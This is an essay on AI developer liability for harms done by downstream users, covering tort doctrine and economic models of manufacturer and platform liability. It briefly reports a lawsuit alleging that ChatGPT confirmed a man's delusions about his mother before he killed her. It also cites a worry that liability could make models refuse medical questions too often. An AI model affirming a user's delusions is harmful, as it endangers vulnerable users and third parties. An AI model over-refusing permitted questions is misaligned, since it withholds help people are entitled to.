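# Does legal liability make AI developers invest in safety when the harm is done by downstream users?

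## How legal responsibility travels along a supply chain

A person or company is legally liable for a harm when a court can punish them or order them to pay the victim. The textbook case has only an injurer and a victim, but many harms involve more parties. For example, a manufacturer sells a product to a dealer, the dealer sells it to a customer, and the customer hurts somebody with it. Lawyers and economists have long argued over whether lawsuits against the manufacturer make it take more care in such cases, and the same debate now extends to companies that develop AI models.

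Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. A software company uses the model to build a drug-dosing assistant, which it sells to clinics. A nurse asks the assistant for a dose, gets a wrong answer and gives the drug without checking, and the patient falls ill. The developer is the upstream firm, at the start of the chain. The software company is an intermediary, known in AI policy as a deployer: a business that puts a model into a product or service for others. The clinic and its nurse are downstream users. The patient is a third party who did not use the software.

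The patient's easiest claim is against the clinic, which is liable for its nurse's carelessness. The patient can also sue the software company for selling an assistant that gives wrong doses or for failing to warn clinics about its errors. The patient can sue the developer on similar grounds, though the developer has defences that the clinic lacks. Prosecutors could charge the nurse if the carelessness was gross enough to be a crime, and the software company if it lied about its tests. They would have little basis for charging the developer unless it broke a criminal law itself or knowingly helped someone else break one.

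### Grounds for a claim

Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Courts recognise a general duty to avoid causing physical injury, but a duty to avoid causing financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's model is used as a sales agent and defrauds a consumer, the consumer may therefore have nobody to sue.

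Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as a rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Product liability falls between the two.

The modern history of legal responsibility along a supply chain starts with a 1916 decision by New York's highest court, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. A wooden wheel that Buick had bought from another firm crumbled while MacPherson was in the car. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer, the dealer. The court disagreed, holding that a manufacturer must take care if its product is dangerous when badly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than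 the buyer will use it without testing it. Since then, a victim has not needed a contract with the manufacturer to sue.

The American Law Institute, a body of legal experts whose "Restatements" of the law many courts follow, sorts product defects into three kinds. The Supreme Court of California gives the usual definitions in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from what the maker intended, as when a soda bottle explodes. A design defect affects every item in the product line. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. The third kind of defect is a lack of adequate warnings about risks that the seller knew or could have known. These rules are all called strict liability, although weighing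 a design's dangers against its benefits is close to asking whether the designer was careful.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". A federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was one. Even if a model is a product, Ramakrishnan points out, product liability covers only things that a firm sells or commercially distributes. A developer that gives a model away without a commercial motive would almost certainly fall outside it and face only negligence claims.

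In a criminal case the state prosecutes, the penalty is a fine or prison, and most serious offences require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. A company can be guilty of an offence that an employee commits on its behalf, even if nobody told the employee to do it. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating a model's acts the same way. For now, an upstream firm is more likely to be charged with aiding someone else's crime, which generally requires that the firm knowingly helped and did more than make an ordinary sale.

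### Where liability stops

A judge can end a negligence case before it reaches a jury by ruling that the defendant had no duty to control what other people did. Car dealers, for instance, don't have to check whether their customers have valid driving licences, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly. Judges fear that without this limit, juries could second-guess every ordinary sale. The protection weakens as the product gets more dangerous. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

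Even a careless upstream firm may avoid liability if someone else's act, known as a superseding cause, breaks the chain of causation. A crime is the standard candidate. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a 2017 commentary, suggested that this doctrine could shield AI developers generally, since outside influences shape a system's behaviour after its release. That looks too generous today. Under the Restatement, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless precisely because it invited that crime. AI developers have publicly pledged to guard against severe misuse, so they will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. California has also barred defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

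Other rules protect the makers of component parts. The court in MacPherson's case declined to say whether he could have sued the firm that made the wheel, because the bad wood led to the accident only after Buick had also failed to inspect the wheel. Under what courts now call the component parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is liable only if the part itself was defective and caused the injury, or if the supplier helped to build it into the finished product and thereby made that product defective. The Supreme Court of Tennessee, among other courts, adopted this rule in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001).

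Suppliers of bulk materials get similar protection, because a seller of sand or kerosene can't become an expert in everything its customers make. In a California case about breast implants, the company that supplied the silicone owed the patients no warning. The court set four conditions: the material was not inherently dangerous, the supplier sold it in bulk to an expert buyer, the buyer changed it substantially, and the supplier had little part in making the final product. Fischer (2002) notes that raw material suppliers are seldom held liable, and gives coffee beans contaminated with arsenic as an exception.

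A developer of general-purpose models can make a similar argument. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases, and harms a patient. He doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. The analogy with sand is weaker for a model with dangerous abilities, which may fail the "not inherently dangerous" condition. It is also weaker when the developer helps its customer adapt the model, because the developer has then taken part in making the final product.

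The asbestos case *Webb* shows how these protections work when the material is plainly dangerous. Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Johns-Manville's cement pipe, which contained traces of crocidolite, passed through two distributors. William Webb handled the pipe for the second distributor between 1969 and 1979, and nobody warned him about the dust. In 2011 he learned he had a fatal cancer. A jury put 49 percent of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18 percent on Special Electric and 33 percent on others. The trial judge then threw out the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville needed no warning.

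California's Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to do so. A supplier can leave it to its buyer to warn end users, but only if the supplier warned the buyer or knew that the buyer understood the danger, and actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have reached the users itself. An upstream firm can often meet this duty at little expense, since a clear label and a trustworthy customer may be enough, with no change to the product.

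### Deterrence, and what weakens it

Deterrence is the change in behaviour caused by the prospect of damages or punishment. In the standard economic account, which Shavell sets out in his survey, a firm compares the cost of a precaution with the expected damages it avoids. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level, and *h* the harm. Society's total cost is *x* + *p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm bears all of it, so it increases spending to the level *x\**, beyond which another dollar of care would save less than a dollar of expected damages. If the rule is instead negligence and courts require exactly *x\**, a firm that spends that much owes no damages, while one that spends less pays for its care and its expected damages, which together exceed *x\**. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care.

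Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect the amount a firm sells. Under negligence, a firm that has taken due care does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to sell less of a product that stays dangerous even when well made. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters less for AI than economists suppose, because a court can treat the release of a very dangerous model as negligent in itself.

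Whether a developer invests in safety can depend on how often victims can trace harm to it. Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 5 percent to 2 percent. The system avoids $3 million in expected damages, so the developer buys it. If victims can trace only half of such harms to the developer, the saving drops to $1.5 million and the developer does not buy it. Tschider, a legal scholar, argues that contractual limits on liability distance AI companies from the harm and obscure where the problem began. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage the testing on which other precautions depend, because test records could later prove that a firm knew of the dangers.

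A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes or if no court can reach it. In Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it cost $30,000. Economists have often used the same term for injurers who never get caught, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, want them to stop. Hackers and thieves often cannot pay or cannot be reached, so their victims look further up the supply chain for somebody who can pay.

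Big companies are also judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the full damages, if the harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and halves the chance. An advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1 percent. Society would want the comprehensive regime, which prevents billions of dollars in expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic regime is its cheapest choice. Safety spending and expected losses total $60 million under that regime, compared with $75 million under the advanced one.

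Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a developer that has taken reasonable care keeps its assets. His figures support this for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one. If courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer will pay $50 million for it to avoid the $60 million. It will not pay $200 million for the comprehensive regime, because that is twice what it expects to lose with no precautions. This fits Shavell's 1986 proof that, under negligence, injurers with too few assets ignore the required standard, while somewhat richer ones meet it in full even though they could not pay for the whole harm.

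Delay similarly reduces the present cost of damages. Webb's diagnosis came 32 years after he last handled the pipe. At 5 percent interest, a payment of $100 million due in 32 years costs a firm about $21 million today. By then, the managers who chose the precautions will have retired.

Liability insurance can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to take precautions. If the insurer can see the firm's precautions and sets premiums accordingly, the firm lowers its premium by taking them. If the insurer can't see them, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and the incentive weakens. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about laws that require firms to insure. Legislatures sometimes remove the threat of liability, as Congress largely did in 2005 for gun makers whose products criminals misuse.

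### What the upstream firm can do

A firm that does feel the threat of liability can respond in four ways. It can make the product safer by design, as when a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. It can screen its customers, for example by verifying their identities, or monitor them for suspicious requests. It can withdraw by refusing to supply a risky group or market. Or it can pass the cost on to others by raising prices or writing contracts that make its customers bear the losses.

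Only safer design and screening or monitoring are investments in safety, because only they make a given use of the product less dangerous. Withdrawal may prevent harm, but risky customers can go to another supplier and harmless ones lose something useful. Ramakrishnan thinks it likely that liability has driven socially valuable vaccines off the market. He cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability. He also expects that a developer strictly liable for every overdose would make its model "clam up" about medicines far too often, which would withdraw one ability from a product that stays on sale. Pass-through only changes who pays. A contract that obliges a deployer to test its application is a mixed case, because the deployer invests in safety but the developer does not.

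Harm can take three routes from a model to a victim, and the upstream firm's legal position differs on each. In the dosing example, if the person who asks the question takes the wrong dose himself, the harm falls on the user, and the developer can't point to another wrongdoer in between. If the nurse carelessly gives the dose to a patient, the harm reaches a third party through the user's fault, and the developer can blame the clinic and the software company. If somebody uses the assistant to poison a relative, the harm reaches a third party through deliberate misuse, and the developer can argue that it had no duty to control a criminal and that the crime broke the chain of causation. Some real cases fit more than one of these routes. One lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusions about his mother and that he then killed her.

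How a developer can respond also depends on how it releases its model. An API provider runs the model on its own computers and sells access through an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The provider can log use, correct faults after release and cut off a customer, even one that has built an adapted version of the model through the interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement. Outside researchers can then study the model closely, but users with modest skill can strip out its safeguards. Because the developer can't monitor these users or take the model back, it has to take its precautions before publishing the weights.

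Publishing a model also makes causation harder to prove, because after a cyberattack there may be no provider's log showing which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan concludes that requiring proof of causation rewards a developer for choosing the riskier form of release. Negligence law reduces this reward slightly, since a jury may find the choice itself careless, but the victims must first identify the model.

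## Models of a manufacturer whose customers harm others

In Shavell's model, the person who causes the accident also chooses how much to spend on preventing it. But when a manufacturer's customers cause the harm, the manufacturer chooses the design and the customers choose how to use it. The standard model of this case is in Hay and Spier (2005), *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*. They find that if all customers are alike, the manufacturer should pay whatever part of the damages the customer can't. If some customers are far more dangerous or far poorer than others, the same rule can leave society worse off.

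In the model, many manufacturers compete to sell a product that sometimes injures bystanders. Each spends *x* on the safety of a unit. A buyer can see *x* before choosing, then spends *y*, in money or effort, on using the unit carefully. The unit has a probability *π(x, y)* of injuring a bystander, who suffers damage *d*. Extra spending by either side lowers this probability, but by less and less. The user has wealth *w* to pay for the damage. Hay and Spier set all other production costs to zero, so a unit costs society *x* + *y* + *π(x, y)d*, the sum of safety, care and expected harm. Ideally, *x* and *y* would minimise this sum, and nobody would buy a unit worth less to them than it cost society.

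### Users who can pay

Suppose that only the user is liable and that *w* is at least as large as *d*. Competition pushes the price down to *x*. The user therefore pays *x* for the unit, *y* for care and *π(x, y)d* in expected damages, and this total equals the cost to society. He has an incentive to be careful and to buy from the manufacturer whose safety spending makes his total smallest, because a cheaper, more dangerous unit would add more to his expected damages than it saved him on the price. Manufacturers therefore invest in safety to win his business, even though victims cannot sue them.

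Economists had already made this argument about products that injure their own buyers, who will pay extra to avoid injury. Hay and Spier credit Hamada (1976), in *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability*, with pointing out that it applies equally to bystanders, as long as they can sue the user. On this view, a wealthy clinic that pays for its nurses' mistakes will look for an accurate dosing assistant, so a software company that wants the clinic's business will look for an accurate model.

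### Users who cannot pay

Shavell's 1986 paper explains much of what goes wrong when *w* is less than *d*. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets. Injurers also take up dangerous activities too readily. Shavell's example is an electric company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Hay and Spier add that manufacturers design worse products, because customers who won't have to pay for most of the harm have little reason to spend more on a safer design.

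If each unit of a product has a 0.0001 chance of causing a $1,000,000 injury, it does $100 of expected harm. A safety feature that costs $20 a unit and halves that chance prevents $50 of expected harm, so it is worth having. But a user with $50,000 can't lose more than that, so the feature cuts his own expected liability only from $5 to $2.50, and he won't pay $20 for it. If all users are like him and the manufacturer isn't liable, nobody buys the feature. A user would need at least $400,000 before the feature paid for itself. Hay and Spier note that users who have the money but are seldom held liable for the harm behave in much the same way.

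Under residual liability, the manufacturer pays the $950,000 that the user can't. Without the feature, it expects to pay $95 a unit, and in a competitive market the price rises by that amount. With the feature, it expects to pay $47.50, so the price rises by $67.50, including $20 for the feature. A manufacturer that leaves the feature out will lose its customers to a rival that charges $27.50 less. The table gives the buyer's cost per unit on top of the basic price, including the damages he expects to pay himself.

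| Who pays the damages | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| A user who can pay in full | $100 | $70 |
| A user with $50,000, and nobody else | $5 | $22.50 |
| A user with $50,000, and the manufacturer pays the rest | $100 | $70 |

In symbols, the price becomes *x* + *π(x, y)(d − w)*, and the user expects to pay *π(x, y)w* himself. These two amounts plus his spending on care again equal society's cost. Manufacturers pass all of their liability on to buyers, but it still gives them a reason to choose safer designs, because a safer design keeps the price down. The higher price also reduces sales. Someone who values the product at $40 above its basic price would buy it if only users were liable, although it costs society at least $70 above that price. Under residual liability, he does not buy it.

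Residual liability doesn't make the users careful. Suppose a $20 locked cabinet would halve the risk that remains after the manufacturer has added the feature. It would reduce expected harm by $25 but the user's own liability by only $1.25, so he doesn't buy one. The manufacturer would save the other $23.75, but it can't see whether he locks the product away. Hay and Spier therefore make the user pay first, up to the limit of his wealth, because he would have even less reason to take care if the manufacturer paid everything. They prove that when buyers are alike, no other division of strict liability between user and manufacturer does better.

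Shavell shows why users won't voluntarily buy the insurance that might make lawsuits against manufacturers unnecessary. In the example, full cover for the product without the feature would cost the user $100 a unit, and $95 of that would pay for losses he would never bear. A law could force him to insure, but Hay and Spier object that manufacturers would still have too little reason to make safer products. That seems too pessimistic if insurers charge less for safer models, because the feature would then cut the premium from $100 to $50 and users would willingly pay $20 for it.

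### Harmless buyers who leave

In their counterexample, Hay and Spier drop the earlier assumption that every buyer is equally dangerous. To isolate the effect on sales, they suppose that nobody can make the product safer and that users have no money to pay damages.

Each unit costs $10 to make. Of every 100 potential buyers, 99 are harmless and value the product at $12.99. The other causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. All 100 should buy, because each harmless buyer values the product at $2.99 more than it costs to make, and the harmful buyer values it at one cent more than the production cost plus the harm. If only users are liable, the price is $10, everybody buys, and society gains $296.02 per 100 buyers.

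Under residual liability, manufacturers owe $300 for every 100 units. They can't tell which buyers are harmful, so they raise the price of every unit by $3, to $13. That is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they stop buying. Only the harmful buyers remain, and manufacturers have to charge them $310, which they pay. Society's gain falls from $296.02 to one cent, and the harmful buyers do as much harm as before.

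The figures are contrived, since the harmless buyers would have stayed if they had valued the product two cents more, but the mechanism is more general. A manufacturer adds to its price the average harm caused by its current customers. The efficient surcharge is the average harm that new customers would cause if the price fell slightly. Suppose that each harmful customer causes $300 of harm and that a tenth of current customers are harmful, so the surcharge is $30. If a small price cut would attract 20 new customers and one would be harmful, their average harm would be $15, and the surcharge is too high. If four would be harmful, their average harm would be $60, and the surcharge is too low.

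Hay and Spier prove that residual liability is better than user liability whenever the harmful buyers are more price-sensitive than the harmless ones, even though the surcharge is then too low. When the harmless buyers are more price-sensitive, either rule can be better. User liability compares more favorably the more the two groups differ in the harm they cause.

For any real product, then, it matters a great deal who stops buying when the price rises. In an earlier draft, Hay and Spier (2003) suppose that criminals are willing to pay more for guns than law-abiding people are. They argue that under manufacturer liability, law-abiding gun owners would bear much of the cost of gun crime, whereas some legal commentators had argued that criminals would bear it. They concede that higher prices may stop people whom no punishment deters from buying some products. They offer no data on which group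 is more sensitive to price.

When the harm is a crime, the answer can also depend on whether the criminal's gains count. The counterexample treats the harmful buyer's $310.01 as a benefit to society, although Hay and Spier call it debatable how a criminal's gains should be treated. If that buyer would pay only $250, he too leaves when the price reaches $310, and the market closes. This prevents $300 of harm but costs the harmless buyers $296.01. Closing the market is then narrowly better if the criminal's gains are given no weight, but worse if they are counted in full.

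The counterexample also leaves out the safer products that residual liability is supposed to bring. Suppose manufacturers could halve the harm by spending $1 a unit. If only users were liable, nobody would pay the dollar, because the users who cause harm have no money to lose. Under residual liability, manufacturers would spend it, and the price would be $12.50, made up of $10 for production, $1 for safety and $1.50 for damages. The harmless buyers would stay, and society would gain $346.02 per 100 buyers, which is $50 more than under user liability. A modest safety improvement can therefore reverse the result. The counterexample applies best to products that manufacturers can't make much safer without spoiling them for harmless users.

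Hay and Spier suggest two fixes. Courts could award less than full damages when the harmless buyers are the ones who stop buying. In the original counterexample, damages at 99 percent of the harm would lower the price to $12.97, and everybody would buy. Alternatively, the government could tax each unit by the amount of harm that additional customers would cause. Courts or the government would need to know how each group of buyers responds to prices. Both fixes also encourage safety less than full damages do, because lower awards weaken the manufacturer's incentive and a flat tax is the same for safe and dangerous designs.

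### Users who differ in wealth

Residual liability causes a different problem when some users can pay for the harm and others can't. In an example from the 2003 draft, a product costs nothing to make and has a one-in-three chance of causing $12 of harm. Expected harm is $4, so anyone who values the product at $4 or more should buy it. Half of the buyers can pay damages in full and half have nothing. The manufacturer owes damages only for the penniless half, which adds $2 to the price of each unit if both groups pay the same price. A solvent buyer pays that $2 for other people's accidents and expects to pay $4 for his own, so he won't buy unless the product is worth at least $6 to him.

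In Hay and Spier's 2005 model, manufacturers can vary the product's safety, and they sell two versions. Penniless buyers get an efficiently safe product at a price that includes the expected damages. Solvent buyers get a safer product with no surcharge, since they will pay their own damages. Manufacturers can't check who is solvent, so the safer version has to be expensive enough that penniless buyers have no reason to switch to it. In the model, the two prices are equal. For example, if the efficient design includes $20 of safety spending and leaves $50 of expected harm, both versions cost $70. In the version for solvent buyers, the full $70 goes on safety, $50 more than is efficient, so liability makes manufacturers invest too much in safety for these customers.

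This arrangement fails if nearly all users are solvent, because a manufacturer could attract both solvent and insolvent users with a cheaper, efficiently safe product. Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability is better only when the share of insolvent users is high enough. Manufacturers that could check a customer's wealth would avoid the problem by charging the two groups different prices. Checking wealth is probably easier when the customers are businesses, which can show a seller their accounts or an insurance policy.

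### Products with several suppliers

Hay and Spier's model has only one manufacturer behind each product, and they leave open which companies should be responsible when several supply the means of harm. Ammunition makes guns more dangerous, so perhaps the ammunition maker should pay too. Timothy McVeigh made the Oklahoma City bomb, which killed 168 people, from fertiliser and diesel fuel and loaded it into a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck-rental company should all be responsible.

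Suppose that four suppliers share the $950,000 equally and only one of them can add the $20 safety feature. The feature would save that supplier $11.88 a unit and the user $2.50. Together that is less than $20, so the supplier leaves it out. The other three would save $35.63 a unit between them, but they can't offer a discount to buyers of the safer unit unless they know who those buyers are. Placing the whole shortfall on the supplier that can add the feature would solve the problem, if a court can work out which one that is. This may be hard for an AI system that one company trained, another adapted and a third put into a product.

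### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that lawsuits cost nothing and that victims always collect what the law owes them. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2010), however, moving a dollar to the victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar in legal expenses. Even at exactly one dollar, residual liability would add more in legal costs than it gains in the $20 example. It raises expected payments to victims from $5 to $50 a unit, adding $45 in legal costs, while the feature brings a net gain of only $30. The rule would break even if legal costs were about 67 cents per dollar paid to victims. This calculation leaves out the value of discouraging excessive sales and of compensating victims. Legal costs also vary a great deal, and Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, note that they may be low when the outcome is predictable and the parties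 settle.

Daughety and Reinganum report that, despite these costs, Polinsky and Shavell accept manufacturer liability for harm to third parties. Bystanders, unlike buyers, can't protect themselves by refusing to pay full price for a dangerous product. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that buyers and bystanders can be hard to tell apart. For instance, a smoker's family breathes the smoke at home without having bought the cigarettes.

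The model also assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is. If they can't, even a solvent user won't pay extra for safety, because he can't tell whether he is getting it. User liability then fails for rich and poor users alike. A manufacturer that is itself liable would still add a $20 feature that saves it $47.50 in damages, even if no customer noticed it. This strengthens the case for manufacturer liability where customers find safety hard to judge, as they often do with AI models. Residual liability alone would not be enough, however, because the manufacturer owes nothing when the user is solvent. The manufacturer would have to pay some of the damages in those cases too. Friehe, Rößler and Dong (2020), in *Liability for Third-Party Harm When Harm-Inflicting Consumers Are Present Biased*, find another reason to shift some of the loss to manufacturers, which is that some users give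 too little weight to future costs.

Hay and Spier's main results concern strict liability. Under negligence, a court that knew the figures would find a manufacturer careless for leaving out the $20 feature. The manufacturer would therefore add it, owe nothing for the accidents that still happened, and raise the price by $20 instead of $67.50. The harmless buyers in Hay and Spier's counterexample would also keep buying under negligence, because a manufacturer that can't make its product safer isn't careless and has no damages to pass on to them.

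As usual under negligence, the price leaves out the harm that remains after precautions, here $50 a unit, so people buy too much of the product. Courts also have to know which precautions are worthwhile, but manufacturers usually know more about that than outsiders do. When manufacturers can't predict what standard a court will set, negligence starts to work like strict liability, as Daughety and Reinganum explain.

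Competition can also matter when a product harms third parties. Daughety and Reinganum show that a monopolist chooses the same level of safety as a competitive firm when the product harms only its buyers and they can see how safe it is. Friehe and co-authors study harm to third parties by replacing Hay and Spier's competing manufacturers with a monopolist that can't tell its customers apart. Residual liability does at least as well as user liability if the customers differ only in wealth, but either rule can be better if they differ in how much harm they cause. Under residual liability, the monopolist may also price out users who can't pay damages, even when society would gain from serving them. The market for the most capable AI models has few sellers, so it probably lies between competition and monopoly.

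Hay and Spier also assume that a manufacturer has no control over its product after the sale. They contrast the manufacturer with an employer, which is liable for its employees' negligence but can supervise and dismiss them. Shavell argued in 1986 that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that the party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. Hay and Spier's assumption fits gun manufacturers and developers that publish model weights fairly well, but not API providers, which can watch how customers use their models and cut them off. Economists have built separate models for suppliers with that power. In the counterexample, a seller that could recognise the one harmful buyer would charge him $310 and everyone else $10, and the harmless buyers would have no reason to leave.

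## Models of platforms and AI providers that can influence their users

A seller can refuse to serve customers it recognises as dangerous, and may pay to identify those it doesn't recognise. Economists have studied this mostly through online platforms, which let advertisers and merchants reach the public and can remove those that cause harm. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) concludes that when these businesses can't fully pay for the harm they do, the platform should pay some or all of the rest. The platform will then raise its fees or spend more on finding the harmful businesses. If the businesses can pay for all the harm, the platform doesn't need to be liable.

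American law has mostly protected platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for what their users post, and a federal appeals court held in 2019 that Amazon was not the seller of goods that other merchants offered on its site. California's courts have been less protective. In a 2021 case about a hoverboard that an overseas merchant had shipped directly to the buyer, the court reasoned that Amazon was well placed to reduce such accidents cheaply. Hua and Spier use a model to examine when that reasoning holds.

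### Higher fees and more checking

In the basic model, a platform offers its users a free service, such as a social network, and charges advertisers for access to those users. Some advertisers are safe and some are harmful. The harmful ones gain more from access than the safe ones do, but they cause more harm than they gain. Each advertiser knows which type it is, but the platform doesn't. The platform can pay to audit its advertisers and block the harmful ones it detects. Users can't avoid the advertisers without leaving the service, so they are in much the same position as bystanders. Hua and Spier note that the analysis would be the same if the victims were outsiders.

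Suppose a platform has 100 potential advertisers, 10 of them harmful. Each harmful advertiser gains $60 from access and has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1,000 loss, so it does $100 of expected harm. Society therefore loses $40 on average for each harmful advertiser that gets access. Each safe advertiser gains $40 from access and harms nobody.

If the advertisers have no assets, lawsuits don't deter the harmful ones, who will pay up to $60 for access. The safe ones will pay only $40, so any fee high enough to keep out the harmful advertisers also keeps out the safe ones. The platform charges $40 and admits everybody. If it isn't liable, it makes $40 from each harmful advertiser and has no reason to look for them. If it has to pay the full $1,000 whenever a loss occurs, each harmful advertiser brings in $40 but costs $100 in expected damages. Blocking one saves the platform $60, so it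 has a reason to audit.

Higher fees can replace audits if the advertisers have some assets. Suppose each can pay $220 in damages. A harmful advertiser now expects to lose $22 in court, so it will pay at most $38 for access, $2 less than a safe one. A platform that isn't liable still charges $38, because it makes $3,800 from all 100 advertisers and would make only $3,600 from the 90 safe ones at $40. If the platform has to pay the other $780 of each loss, admitting everybody costs it $780 in expected damages and leaves it with $3,020. It therefore raises the fee to $40, and the harmful advertisers leave.

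| Damages each advertiser can pay | Most a harmful advertiser will pay for access | Platform without liability | Platform liable for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | Charges $40, admits everybody, doesn't audit | Charges $40 and audits |
| $220 | $38 | Charges $38, admits everybody, doesn't audit | Charges $40, and harmful advertisers leave |
| $500 | $10 | Charges $40, and harmful advertisers leave | The same |

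In Hay and Spier's model of manufacturers, a higher price could drive away harmless buyers and leave the dangerous ones. With a platform, which customers leave first depends on how much the dangerous ones expect to pay in damages. The more they expect to pay, the less access is worth to them and the more likely they are to leave first. User liability and platform liability can therefore work together.

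The same reasoning applies to an API provider, although Hua and Spier don't discuss AI. A swindler who uses a model to write fraudulent messages and doesn't expect to be caught resembles the penniless advertiser. He is probably willing to pay more for access than an ordinary customer, so a higher price won't keep him out and the provider has to monitor its users. A small but solvent software company with a careless product is more like the advertiser with $220 or $500.

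A small share of liability may not change a platform's behavior. In the example with penniless advertisers, a platform that owes less than $400 of each $1,000 loss still profits from harmful advertisers at a fee of $40, so it doesn't audit. If the platform can charge the harmful advertisers it detects a special price, it could ask each one for $60 and would block them only if it owed more than $600 of each loss. Hua and Spier rule out such prices in their main model but note that allowing them would call for more platform liability.

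### When platform liability is excessive or unnecessary

When advertisers cannot pay damages, full liability makes the platform audit too much. Blocking a harmful advertiser saves the platform $60 but saves society only $40, because the platform ignores the $20 profit the advertiser would have kept after paying its fee. Suppose a basic audit costs $100 and catches five of the ten harmful advertisers, while a thorough one costs $250 and catches eight. The three extra detections cost $150 and are worth $120 to society but $180 to a fully liable platform, so the platform chooses the thorough audit even though the basic one is better for society.

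Lowering the platform's share of each loss to $800 solves the problem. Each harmful advertiser then costs the platform $80 in expected damages and brings in $40, so the platform's loss matches society's, and it chooses the basic audit. Hua and Spier give the general formula. Let *d* be the harm, *w* the amount that an advertiser can pay, and *θ*<sub>b</sub> and *θ*<sub>g</sub> the chances that a harmful and a safe advertiser cause it. Let *ŵ* be the level of advertiser liability at which both types would pay the same fee, which is $200 in the example. When *w* is no higher than *ŵ*, the best amount for the platform to pay is

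*d* − *w* − (1 − *θ*<sub>g</sub>/*θ*<sub>b</sub>)(*ŵ* − *w*).

The first two terms are the harm that the advertiser can't pay for. The last is a discount for the profit that a harmful advertiser keeps.

That discount makes sense only if the harmful advertiser's profit should count as a gain to society. If the advertiser is a fraudster whose profit shouldn't count, blocking him saves society $60 too, and the platform should pay in full. The discount is easier to defend when the advertiser is a legitimate business whose product is sometimes dangerous.

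Audits can also block safe advertisers by mistake. Hua and Spier find that these mistakes leave the best level of liability the same or raise it, because the platform loses a fee for each safe advertiser it blocks and so already has less reason to audit. Legal costs can also justify more liability, because when suing is expensive, victims bring too few claims to motivate the platform. But if those costs exceed the benefits of better auditing, it may be best to have no platform liability.

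Platform liability is less useful when users can refuse each transaction, as they can on a shopping site. Buyers who expect dangerous goods pay less, merchants then earn less, and the platform has to lower its fees. A platform that removes dangerous merchants can therefore charge the others more. If buyers can see how well it audits and take all of the harm into account, it has enough reason to audit even without liability. It may even audit too much, and liability can't improve the outcome.

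Buyers often can't see how well a platform audits. When they can't, liability helps even if buyers bear all the harm and fully understand the risk, just as it does when they can't judge how safe a manufacturer's design is. Buyers may also ignore harm to other people, such as neighbours whose homes burn when a hoverboard's battery catches fire. Both problems seem common with AI models. Users can see little of a provider's safety work, and the target of an AI-written fraud has no say in which model the fraudster uses.

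Strict liability usually reduces sales more than negligence does because it raises the price more, but many chatbots and social networks are free. In *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023), a platform that makes enough money from advertising or data charges its users nothing. When the service is free, both rules lead to the same amount of use if the victims are bystanders, but strict liability attracts more users if the users themselves are the victims. Both rules lead to efficient precautions in the model, so the choice between them affects only how many people use the service.

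### Liability that makes someone else less careful

In Hua and Spier's main model, businesses are harmful or safe from the start. But real merchants can make their products safer, and making the platform liable may weaken their incentive to do so. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) studies a platform that decides how to share liability with its sellers. The platform chooses to bear none, because taking on a share would reduce the sellers' investment in safety.

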